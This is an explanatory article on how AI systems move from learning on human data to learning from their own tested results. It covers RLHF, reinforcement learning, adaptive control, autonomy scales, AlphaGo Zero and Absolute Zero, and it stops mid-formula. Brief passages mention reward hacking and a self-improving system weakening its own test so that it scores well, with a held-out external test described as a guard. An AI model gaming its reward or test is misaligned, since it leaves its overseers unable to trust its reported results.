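# The "line of departure" in AI: from learning on human data to creating, testing and acting in closed loops

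## From learning on human data to learning from one's own results

Most of the AI systems that became widely known in the early 2020s learned from human data, which is material that people produced, such as books, web pages, worked examples, and judgements about which of two answers was better. A system can also learn from its own results. It makes an attempt, a check shows whether the attempt worked, and the outcome changes what the system does next. Game-playing programs have learned this way since at least the 1990s, and from about 2024 developers of language models increasingly used this method, first in mathematics and programming. The "line of departure" is the point at which a system's improvement comes mainly from data that it generates and tests itself.

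### What a language model learns from people

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the longest stage of its training, the network learns to predict the next token in human-written text, where tokens are words or fragments of words. At each position, it sees only the preceding text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token the writer actually used. Suppose a textbook contains "water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" and the network gave "Celsius" a probability of 0.25. The loss there is about 1.39. If adjusting the weights raises the probability to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.69. Over trillions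 of tokens, the weights come to encode a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning, since all of these help the network predict the next token. Training also treats whatever the person wrote as the right answer, including any mistakes.

A network that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions, so it may follow one question with five more, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore fine-tune it on demonstrations, which pair an instruction with a good response. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it counts only the tokens of the response, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Training on demonstrations from a varied mixture of tasks also improves performance on tasks outside the mixture, and larger models gain disproportionately.

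Demonstrations are slow to write, and people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback exploits this. Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models from GPT-3. They first trained the model on demonstrations. Then people compared answers that the model had written, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and under the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the language model's weights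 to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3.

By that last step the model is learning from text that it wrote itself, but people still supply the standard in two ways. The score is a prediction of human opinion, and the training objective usually subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift away from those of the fine-tuned model, which had learned to imitate demonstrations. The penalty guards against reward hacking, in which a system finds ways to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. It also keeps the model close to what people have already shown it.

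### Reinforcement learning in general

Human feedback is only one possible source of reward. Reinforcement learning is the general method of learning "to achieve a goal by trial and error", as the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton put it in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). An agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, such as a chess move, a turn of a robot's wrist or a line of code. The surroundings change, and the agent receives a reward, a number for how good the outcome was. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy, and today this is usually a neural network. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Such a policy may accept a worse result now for a better position later, as a chess player does when giving up a pawn.

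In one common method for improving a policy, the agent attempts the same task several times. For each attempt, the training algorithm computes the small change to the weights that would make that attempt more probable, then multiplies the change by the attempt's reward minus the average reward. This makes attempts that did better than average more likely and the rest less likely. Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses nearly the same calculation, except that the multiplier is always one and the text was written by someone other than the agent.

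A model can therefore learn a solution that nobody has ever written down, provided it produces that solution at least once and the solution scores well. But a network with random weights would output nonsense for longer than anyone could wait before producing a working program, and every reward until then would be zero. Pretraining on human text avoids this problem by making sensible attempts common enough for trial and error to select among them.

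### One loop in four steps

For example, a model might have to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. It first *generates* eight attempts. Six sort the list and return the middle element. The other two do the same for odd-length lists, but correctly return the average of the two middle elements for even-length lists.

In the *test* step, a computer runs each program on a few lists whose median is known. The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2.5, but the six simpler programs return 2 or 3, so they get a reward of 0. The two correct programs get 1. The verifier is whatever determines whether an attempt succeeded. Here it is the test cases and the computer that runs them. In other systems it is the rules of a game, a measurement or a second model.

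The *update* turns the result into a change in the system. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct program gets a multiplier of 0.75 and each faulty one −0.25. After the weights are adjusted, the model is a little more likely to treat even-length lists separately, and perhaps to handle special cases in other problems. A coding assistant may instead update without changing its weights, by reading the failed test, keeping it in its working text and writing a second version. Silver and Sutton's definition of reinforcement learning covers both kinds of update.

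The system then *acts*, using its changed policy in whatever environment it has. It may attempt a new exercise, or its code may go into use, where it processes data that no exercise contained and produces new errors. The system learns from these results in the next round. The loop is closed when the tested result of an output changes what the system does next.

What the model learns depends heavily on the test cases. If they had included only lists of odd length, all eight programs would have passed. Every reward would have equalled the average, so every multiplier would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing about the fault. Although nobody looked at the eight programs, people still chose the exercise and wrote the test cases. The system would need additional components to do those jobs itself.

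Coding was an early field for such loops because running a program takes few resources and the outcome is hard to dispute. Language models first learned to use software tools largely from human examples, as Silver and Sutton recount. Developers then relied increasingly on the results models got from running their own code.

### The phrase "line of departure"

In land warfare, a line of departure is a line that commanders designate to coordinate the start of an attack. Units prepare behind it. Crossing it does not mean that the attack has succeeded or that the units no longer need supplies from the rear. In AI, the phrase is borrowed and has no fixed definition. The comparison is helpful but limited. Human data corresponds to the preparation, and beyond the line a system advances mainly by using its own results.

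A military commander marks the line of departure on a map beforehand, so everyone can tell which side they are on. For a learning system, the answer depends on how one measures whether it learns "mainly" from its own results. Possible measures include the number of training examples, the computing time, and how much of the system's ability would disappear without its self-generated data. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, is past the line on any of these measures, since it played itself millions of times and used "no data from human games", as Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* puts it. DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof is harder to place. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians and went on to generate a hundred million more. That puts it well past the line by number of examples, but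 doesn't show how far it would have got without the human proofs it started from.

Recursive self-improvement is a related term with a much stricter definition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that no system has reached that point. By contrast, a system can cross the line of departure while people still design everything around it, as AlphaGo Zero did when it got better at Go within a setup that engineers had built. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, September 2026) reported that developers saw recursive self-improvement approaching, but that people still supervised the models involved.

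### Silver and Sutton's "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton's essay, a chapter written for the book *Designing an Intelligence*, makes the fullest published case for moving past human data. Both had a stake in this argument. Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and helped create AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero. Sutton, a Turing Award winner, developed some of the field's basic methods. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces the argument back to "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 piece in which Sutton argued that lasting advances come from large-scale learning and search, and seldom from building human insight into the machine.

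Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning mastered backgammon, Go, poker, StarCraft and the handling of a Rubik's cube. These tasks had a simulator and a clear score, and the methods did not carry over to open-ended problems that have neither. The era of human data solved the problem of breadth, since one language model could both write poetry and summarise a contract. In their view, though, it lost the ability of a system to discover knowledge for itself, as AlphaZero had done when it found new strategies in chess and Go. The era of experience is supposed to combine this ability with breadth. They illustrate the sequence with a curve, presented as a sketch, of the share of the field's effort that goes into reinforcement learning. The share falls after AlphaZero and rises again with AlphaProof.

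Their case against relying on human data has two parts, one about supply and one about content. They wrote in 2025 that most of the high-quality sources that could still improve a strong system "have either already been, or soon will be consumed", and that progress from supervised learning alone was "demonstrably slowing", but they gave no figures for either claim. The second part is that no archive contains a theorem that nobody has proved. This argument would hold even if the supply of text were endless, and I think it is the stronger one, though it needs a qualification.

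A model that has only imitated people can still combine known results in a way no person has tried. Silver and Sutton partly allow for this, since they say only that imitation "in isolation" is unlikely to lead to superhuman ability across many important topics.

A fixed procedure for producing synthetic examples soon falls behind the system that trains on them, so Silver and Sutton want a source of data that gets richer as the learner gets stronger. An agent's own interactions have this property. For example, a chess player reaches harder positions as it improves. People disagree about how soon such sources could take over. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes optimists who expect that, within months of automating AI research, AI systems will generate the data and learning environments for their successors, and others who think this view leaves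 out serious obstacles.

Silver and Sutton expect agents of the new era to differ from the chatbots of the early 2020s in four ways. First, their experience will run in long *streams*, whereas a chatbot typically carried little or nothing from one conversation to the next. A health assistant, for example, might follow someone's sleep and activity for months and adjust its advice. Second, their *actions and observations* will be grounded in an environment, so they will operate computers, laboratory equipment or a telescope as well as exchange text with a user. Third, their *rewards* will come from measured consequences, such as exam results or the strength of a material. Fourth, they will *plan and reason* in ways that need not copy human thought. Silver and Sutton suggest that a machine that had learned to reason from the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in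 terms of spirits, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it. They propose that agents build a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of actions, and correct it whenever a prediction fails.

A system can have some of these features without the others. AlphaGo Zero had a perfectly grounded reward, the result of the game, but no lifelong stream of experience. An assistant could remember its user for years and still learn only from ratings. The reward matters most for the line of departure, because it determines whether the system learns by testing its output or from people's opinions of it.

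In training on human preferences, a rater judges a proposed action before anyone has seen what it leads to. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and they write that it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. Suppose a health assistant proposes an unusual exercise plan that would work very well. The rater finds it odd and marks it down, the update makes such plans less likely, and the assistant stops proposing them, so nobody learns that the plan was good. A grounded signal, such as the user's resting heart rate some months later, would have rewarded the plan.

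Human ratings do limit what a system can learn, but the limit is what raters can recognise as good, which is often well above what they could do themselves. Many people can follow a proof that they would never have found. Results like InstructGPT's cannot show where this limit lies, because raters' preferences were both the source of the reward and the measure of success. Grounded signals also have limits. A low resting heart rate is not the same as health, and somebody has to decide that it should count. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this difficulty and sketch a way for users to guide how such signals combine into a reward.

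They add a caveat in a footnote: "Experience and human data are not exact opposites." A dog learns entirely from experience, and people are a large part of what it experiences. By the same reasoning, a person can be the source of a grounded reward. Someone who eats the cake and reports that it was dry is measuring a consequence, whereas an expert who reads the recipe and predicts a dry cake is prejudging it. Both are human feedback, but the argument about the ceiling applies only to the expert's verdict.

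Gathering experience can be dangerous, slow and expensive in ways that using existing text is not. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports on a forum in Heidelberg in September 2025 where Silver presented these ideas. The particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting a learning system steer the magnets of the Large Hadron Collider, where one wrong move would send protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer, another physicist on the panel, said that trial and error works well where experiments are fast and practically free, as in Go, but that even harmless experiments on a physical system take time and money. Silver agreed that the method belongs where mistakes are small and the system can learn from them before it makes big ones. The Decoder raises the separate problem that many tasks have no clear right or wrong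 answer. The reasoning models of 2025 had become much stronger at mathematics, where answers can be checked, but had not necessarily improved at creative work.

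## How a self-directed loop differs from ordinary automation

A household thermostat is a closed loop because it measures the effect of its own actions and responds to the measurement, but it never gets better at heating a house. Feedback alone therefore can't mark the line of departure. Control engineering has precise terms for what the thermostat lacks.

### Feedback with a fixed rule

Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, call a system closed-loop when its parts influence each other in a cycle. A heater changes the temperature of a room, and the temperature, measured by a thermometer, changes what the heater does. Cutting the thermometer's wire opens the loop, because the heater then runs the same way whatever the room's temperature.

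A thermostat that uses proportional control sets the heater's power by the formula u = K(r − y), where u is the power, r is the target temperature and y is the reading. K, the gain, is the power supplied per degree of error. Suppose K is 500 watts per degree and the target is 20 °C. At 18 °C, the heater produces 1,000 watts. Now suppose it is 0 °C outside and the house loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the outside air. The temperature settles where heat supplied equals heat lost, so 500(20 − y) = 100y, which gives about 16.7 °C. The house stays about 3.3 degrees too cold because the heater produces power only while there is some error. Nothing in the loop changes K, so the error will be the same whenever these conditions recur.

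Engineers usually remove this shortfall with integral control, which adds up the error over time and makes the power depend on the sum. While the room is too cold, the sum grows, and the power grows with it until the error disappears. The sum acts as a memory of past errors, but the designer's rule for converting it into heat stays the same.

Fixed rules can control very complex machines. In 2005 a team from Caltech entered a driverless van called Alice in a US government-sponsored desert race. Alice built maps from its cameras and laser scanners, planned its own path and drove more than 500 kilometres in testing, but the team tuned its algorithms when they needed it.

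### When results change the rule

Adaptive control lets measured performance change K. Interest in it grew in the 1950s, when high-performance aircraft met such a range of flying conditions that no single set of gains suited them all. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea to a 1957 definition of an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to perform better. A year later came the MIT rule, which puts a second loop around the ordinary one. It compares the actual output y with the output the designer wanted, y_m, and changes the gain at the rate

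dK/dt = −γ · e · (∂e/∂K), where e = y − y_m.

Here ∂e/∂K is the effect on the error of a small increase in the gain, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. In the cold house, e is negative. A higher gain would warm the house, so ∂e/∂K is positive. The right-hand side is therefore positive, and K rises. At 2,000 watts per degree, the house would settle at about 19 °C without anyone having adjusted the controller.

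The MIT rule can also make a system unstable if the adjustment lags too far behind the measurement. *Adaptive Control*, a set of Lund University lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, describes a "brave period" in which engineers went straight from an idea to a flight test, sometimes with disastrous results. Theorists worked out the conditions for stability afterwards.

A controller can change its gain without being adaptive in this sense. In gain scheduling, engineers work out the gains beforehand and the controller looks them up in a table, for instance by airspeed. K changes throughout the flight, but how well the aircraft flies does not affect it, so the controller does not correct a wrong entry in the table.

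Reinforcement learning is a close relative of adaptive control. Sutton, who later argued for an "era of experience" in an essay with Silver, co-wrote a 1992 paper titled "Reinforcement Learning Is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control". An adaptive autopilot and AlphaGo Zero both learn from results. But the autopilot adjusts a few numbers in a formula that an engineer wrote, using data from whatever route the pilot flies. AlphaGo Zero adjusted millions of weights and learned from positions produced by its own play.

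### Five things a loop can change

Based on this contrast, the list below sorts systems by what their tested results can change. No field has adopted it as a standard.

- The *action* is what the system does next while its rule stays the same, as when a thermostat turns the heat on.
- The *policy* includes a controller's gain, a network's weights and any stored notes that the system consults when it chooses an action.
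- The *problems* are the tasks or situations from which the system learns. An early relative is the "dual control" that the control theorist Feldbaum proposed in 1960, in which a controller deliberately disturbs a process to find out how it behaves.
- The *test* is the verifier that scores the attempts.
- The *goal* is what the test is meant to serve.

A system that can revise its own test may make it easier, so changes to the test need particular care. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) guard against this by adding a second test outside the system, with tasks and a scoring rule that the learning part cannot read, train on or modify.

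In management theory, Chris Argyris called changing the goal "double-loop learning." *What is Double-Loop Learning?* repeats the usual example of a thermostat. Turning up the heat whenever a room falls below 68 °F is single-loop learning, and changing the setting itself is double-loop learning. But whether a change counts as double-loop depends on how the goal is defined. Some thermostats learn a household's habits and start lowering the target at night. Such a device has changed its goal if the goal is 68 °F, but it has only improved its policy if the goal is to match what the household wants.

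*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) instead separates changes to the learner, to the procedure by which it learns, and to the "improver" that revises that procedure. Under this scheme, a robot that acquires a new policy by reinforcement learning has changed only as a learner, because its reward and training algorithm stayed fixed. The five-item list has no separate item for the learning procedure, which is a weakness. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish a system's behaviour in use, its policy, its evaluator and the research process that produces such systems. They deliberately take the objective as given, so their scheme doesn't cover whether a system is still pursuing the right objective.

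### What the published scales measure

Older classifications of automation do not distinguish self-directed loops from ordinary automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines automation as the "independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system", where a human formerly carried out that function. This definition fits AlphaGo Zero as well as it fits a thermostat, which replaced someone tending a stove.

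The best-known scale comes from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which builds on earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. Its ten levels run from level 1, where the computer gives no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the person. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. Parasuraman and colleagues applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, since a machine may gather all the information without choosing the action.

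Recent scales for AI agents have the same focus. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the role the user still plays, and treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's ability. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) runs from automating a single task to performing all tasks without oversight or control.

All these scales measure who decides, but not who supplied the material the machine learned from. Alice ranks high on them because it drove with nobody at the wheel, although its skill came from a team of engineers. A chess program that learned from the results of games against itself is at level 4 if it now only suggests moves to a human player.

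Zhou and colleagues describe this gap as the difference between execution autonomy and improvement autonomy. They observe that robots have gained much of the first, but people still collect the data, diagnose the failures and choose which updates to keep. Their scale, from L0 to L5, therefore grades improvement autonomy. A robot that keeps no changes it has made is at L0, however skilfully it works. At L1 it improves its performance on one task, and at L2 it also revises its own improvement procedure. At L3 it improves across several tasks, and at L4 it also revises the procedure for doing so. L5 requires independent evidence that each update yields a larger gain than the one before. Zhou and colleagues found no robot in the literature that met their full definition of recursive self-improvement.

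Even this scale does not directly measure the share of human data, since a robot's stored experience may include material from people. It comes close, though, because an improvement counts only if it depends on what happened when the robot acted, in the real world or in a physics simulator.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the five-item list to systems that are easy to confuse.

| System | What its results change | Where its learning material comes from |
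|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a fixed gain | The action | It has none |
| Scripted factory robot | Nothing | It has none |
| Spam filter retrained nightly | The policy | Reports from users |
| Automated hyperparameter search | The learning procedure, and through it the policy | Usually a dataset that people assembled, plus the scores of trial runs |
| Coding agent with frozen weights | The action | Test results, which it loses after the task |
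| Game player in self-play training | The policy and the problems | Its own games |

A hard-coded factory robot ranks below a thermostat in autonomy, although it looks far more advanced. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) places such machines at level zero of an autonomy scale and notes that they keep running even if the object they handle is missing.

A spam filter learns from data that its own behaviour partly shapes. People report the junk that reaches their inbox but seldom check the spam folder for good messages, so the filter receives far more reports of missed spam than of wrongly blocked mail. Every label is still a person's judgement. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls learning passive when only outside data or an outside schedule triggers it. A filter retrained nightly on user reports fits that description, and it can improve for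 years without crossing the line of departure.

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer normally chooses before training, such as how large each adjustment to the weights should be. A search program might train fifty versions of a model, score each on examples held back from training, and use the early scores to choose later settings. Zhou and colleagues note that such programs generally start afresh on each new problem, although some carry over lessons from earlier searches. The model usually still learns from examples people collected, even though changing how it learns seems more radical than changing a policy. The five items are therefore not successive levels, because a system can change fundamental parts of its own training and still draw nearly everything it knows from human data.

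Definitions differ most on the coding agent, which tries again after a failed test while its weights stay frozen. Gao and colleagues count an agent's working text as part of its policy, so the failed test technically changes the policy. But they also require the effect to persist, and this one disappears when the session ends. If the agent saves a note such as "this project's dates put the day first" and loads it the next morning, the change to the policy lasts, even though the weights stay the same. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) makes a basic division between updates to the model and updates to its scaffolding, such as prompts, memory and tools.

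Self-play comes closest to a self-directed loop because the problems get harder as the player improves, though the rules of the game still supply the test and the goal is still to win. This is true only during training. Once the developers freeze the weights and enter the program in a tournament, the result of each move affects only the program's next move.

### When a model reads its own output

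A language model predicts each new token from the text so far, including its own output, but this cycle doesn't test the output. In a comment on the online essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Jordan Reynolds calls such a system merely autoregressive, meaning that each output depends on earlier ones. Reynolds argues that in a closed loop, the system must also receive an evaluation of its output against some objective.

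A chatbot that writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney may go on to describe the parliament's harbour views, because nothing in the text marks the mistake. By contrast, a coding agent that reads "expected 2.5, got 2" gets information that its program did not contain. A thermostat also passes Reynolds's test, because r − y, the difference between the target and measured temperatures, is an evaluation. Evaluation is therefore necessary for a self-directed loop but doesn't distinguish it from ordinary automation.

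Self-criticism falls in between. A developer can ask a model to evaluate its own draft, but the evaluation comes from the same network that made the mistake. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that language models without external feedback largely failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse. They also describe a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved faithfulness to the original meaning less, and less consistently. Models do better when they review a draft against an explicit requirement, such as a word limit. These findings concern models revising text without outside help. Chen and colleagues found that by 2026 almost every new system based its criticism on an external signal, such as the result of running code.

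### In, on and out of which loop?

Discussions of automation often describe people as in, on or out of the loop. *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* (Saxton, 2026) gives the usual meanings. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. A person on the loop supervises while the system acts and can stop it. When people are out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time to matter. Saxton adds a fourth arrangement, in which people shape the data and the model before anyone switches the system on.

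Chen and colleagues apply nearly the same terms to improvement rather than action. In their usage, a human in the loop reviews each change to the system, and a human on the loop audits results and controls deployment while an automatic signal drives the changes. They reserve "closed loop" for systems that create, check and apply their own improvements without human review. By that definition, a self-training program is not closed-loop if a manager must approve every new version, though a control engineer would still call it closed-loop.

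The phrases are clear only when the writer says which loop they refer to. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find, track and fire at a missile with no human input, because a missile skimming the sea leaves two or three seconds to react. People are out of its action loop, although they decide when to switch it on. The chess adviser has a human in its action loop, since a player approves every move, but nobody approved the millions of updates that taught the program to play. Nobody checks each decision the spam filter makes about an email, but people supply every label it learns from.

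People can also be involved in some parts of a loop but not others. A reviewer who approves each weekly version of a coding model may see a summary of its scores, but won't see the hundreds of thousands of attempts that produced them. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed describe systems of roughly this kind, with an automatic signal and a human auditor. The papers were classified largely by rules, with corrections by one annotator. The survey covered industrial work only where companies had published it, so the finding is good evidence about open research but weaker evidence about the leading laboratories.

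### A difference of kind or of degree

People who see a sharp break between self-directed loops and ordinary automation can argue as follows.

1. A fixed rule limits what a machine can achieve, as the gain K leaves the house 3.3 degrees too cold.
2. In ordinary automation only people change the rule, so each improvement waits until someone finds a fault and corrects it.
3. In a self-directed loop, tested results change the rule, and the new rule produces the attempts from which the system learns next.
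4. Such a system can therefore keep improving while nobody works on it.

One argument is that self-directed loops differ in kind from ordinary automation, because a system either can use its results to change the rule it follows or cannot. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* gives a version of this argument, in which an open-loop system can carry out a plan but cannot revise it based on what happened, so someone else has to improve the system. Gao and colleagues similarly define self-evolution by its "locus of autonomy", and contrast it with pipelines in which engineers choose the data and schedule the updates.

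One objection to this distinction is that older automation also adapted to its own results. In the 1950s, adaptive autopilots were already adjusting their control rules in response to results, and flying with each new gain produced the data for the next adjustment. Reynolds writes that advanced factories have used neural networks in closed-loop control since the mid-1990s, with hard limits on how far and how fast the controllers may adapt. If these machines count as self-directed, the break came long before modern AI. Otherwise, anyone defending the distinction must say how much adaptation is enough, which is a question of degree.

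The distinction is also hard to define mathematically, because what counts as "the rule" depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the gain K and the formula that adjusts it are treated as one system, that system is a fixed controller in which K is just a stored number, like the running sum in integral control. AlphaGo Zero can be described the same way, since its weights changed with every round of training but the algorithm that changed them did not. The claim that a fixed rule sets a limit then applies to learning systems too, with the training algorithm as the fixed rule. Zhou and colleagues argue that in most current self-improvement, the improvements can be no better than the fixed procedure that finds them.

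Several surveys accordingly describe a range of systems. Gao and colleagues place systems between "proto-evolution" and "strong self-evolution", and treat full independence from people as an aspiration. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a progression from fixed loops that improve a solution, to systems that modify the agent, to the most ambitious systems, which modify the process that produces further modifications. A reply under *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* grants that some systems are "more closed than others", because more information returns to them and they make more use of it.

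The argument for a difference of kind is right about each item taken separately. Once the policy is defined, test results either feed into it or they don't. In practice, this means that if the engineers left for a year, a scripted robot would still repeat the same movements, while a self-play program might become far stronger.

The objection is right about the line of departure, because "mainly" refers to a proportion. A coding model might learn from 900 solutions by human programmers and 100 of its own that passed their tests. Its developers could then shift the mixture to 800 and 200, and continue until most of the solutions are its own. By a simple count, the model crosses the line at 500, but nothing special happens to it there. Its loop had already closed when the first of its own tested solutions changed its weights.

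## How systems generate their own problems and training data

A coding model that learns mostly from its own solutions may still need people to write the exercises. Board games were an early way to avoid this dependence, because two players produce new positions by playing each other.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, learned partly from people. One neural network, the policy network, learned to predict the moves of expert players and then improved by reinforcement learning. Another, the value network, was trained on games the policy network had played against itself and learned to predict the winner. During a match, a search procedure used both networks to look ahead. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4–1 in March 2016.

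*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Its single network started from random weights. For each board position, the network outputs a probability p for every move and a number v, between −1 and 1, that estimates whether the player to move will win. Training repeats four steps.

1. *Search.* Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each one follows a line of play, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has seldom tried. The network evaluates the position at the end of the line, and the program adds this value to the average for every move along the way.
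2. *Play.* Good moves collect more visits during the search. The program turns the visit counts into probabilities π, which are usually a better guide than p, and uses them to choose a move. It plays both sides until the game ends.
3. *Record.* The program stores every position with its π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. *Retrain.* Training adjusts the weights on positions drawn from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. It takes over the job of generating games only if it wins more than 55% of them.

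The loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. Suppose v is 0.2 and the player goes on to win. The first term is then 0.64, and it shrinks as v rises towards 1. Suppose also that there are two sensible moves. The network gives each a probability of 0.5, while the search gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The second term is 0.69, and it falls to its minimum of 0.50 when p matches π. The last term, in which c is 0.0001, keeps the weights θ small to stop the network memorising particular games. The second term works like the loss in language-model pretraining, except that the network imitates the program's own search instead of a person.

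The network improves by imitating its own search because the search plays much better than the network alone. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning, the finished program was rated 5,185. Its network was rated 3,055 when it picked its most probable move without looking ahead. Each round of training transfers some of the search's advantage to the network, and the next search uses the improved network.

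The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself. It then beat the program that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 online against top professionals, by 89 games to 11. The match against Master is better evidence about the effect of human data, because Master used the same network design and learning algorithm but was first trained on human games. Master also used some hand-designed features, so the match doesn't fully isolate that effect.

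Silver and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of network purely to imitate expert moves. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and eventually favored some previously unknown variations. Surprisingly, it was late to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human players learn early.

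People still supplied Go's rules and scoring, a network shaped to fit a 19 × 19 grid, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game. They also tuned the search settings using results from earlier training runs. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi as well as Go.

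### Why an equal opponent sets suitable problems

A beginner who plays only against a world champion loses every game and learns little, because the results are all identical, as they were when all eight median programs passed. A player who always beats a novice learns just as little. If the chance of winning is w, the variance of the result (counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0) is w(1 − w). This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 for a player who wins 99% of the time. Playing against a copy of oneself keeps the match close to even without anyone adjusting the difficulty.

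Evenly matched copies could still play almost the same game over and over. To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero chose the first 30 moves of each game at random in proportion to π, and added noise to the search so that any legal move might be tried.

Self-play of this kind requires a two-sided game, in which every good move by one player is a problem for the other. Programming exercises have no opponent, so something has to write them. If that is another learning system, it needs its own reward.

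### Absolute Zero: programming exercises without human authors

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model as both the proposer, which writes exercises, and the solver, which attempts them. Each exercise involves a Python program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. For example, a program that adds up the squares of the numbers in a list outputs 14 for the input [1, 2, 3].

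- In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and the input and must predict the output, 14.
- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output and must find an input that fits. The list [3, 2, 1] would also be correct.
- In *induction*, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and must write the program. Pairs that it has not seen serve as the test.

For deduction and abduction exercises, the proposer writes a program and an input, and a code executor (ordinary software that runs Python) computes the output. The model can therefore set itself exercises that it can't yet solve and still get a correct answer to learn from. The executor also filters out programs that crash, call packages that might damage the machine, or give different outputs when run twice. To encourage variety, the prompt includes some of the proposer's past exercises and an instruction to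 write a different one.

Zhao and colleagues trained several open models in this way. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a programming model with 7 billion weights, rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 mathematics problems collected by people, scored 48.6. On coding alone, the new model scored 61.6, only 0.3 points above the best model trained on human exercises. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points to 39.1, although none of its exercises was a mathematics problem in the usual sense. This was still well below the 45.8 scored by the best model trained on mathematics problems.

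The gains depended heavily on the starting model. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B, which started out much weaker at both subjects, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method that used human problems. "Zero data" in the paper's title means that people supplied no exercises for this stage of training. They did supply a pretrained model, the Python language, the three types of exercise and the prompts. They also wrote one seed exercise, a function that returns its input unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues write that the model could have started without it.

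### How two proposer rewards compare

If the proposer's reward ignored difficulty, it could fill the training set with exercises that were trivial or impossible. Absolute Zero estimates difficulty by having the solver attempt each exercise several times. If s is the share of correct attempts, the proposer's reward is

0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a different formula and a different measure of success. They train two copies of a model separately, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. Since there is no executor, the Solver's most common answer to a question counts as the correct one. If p̂ is the share of attempts that gave this answer, the Challenger's reward is

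1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

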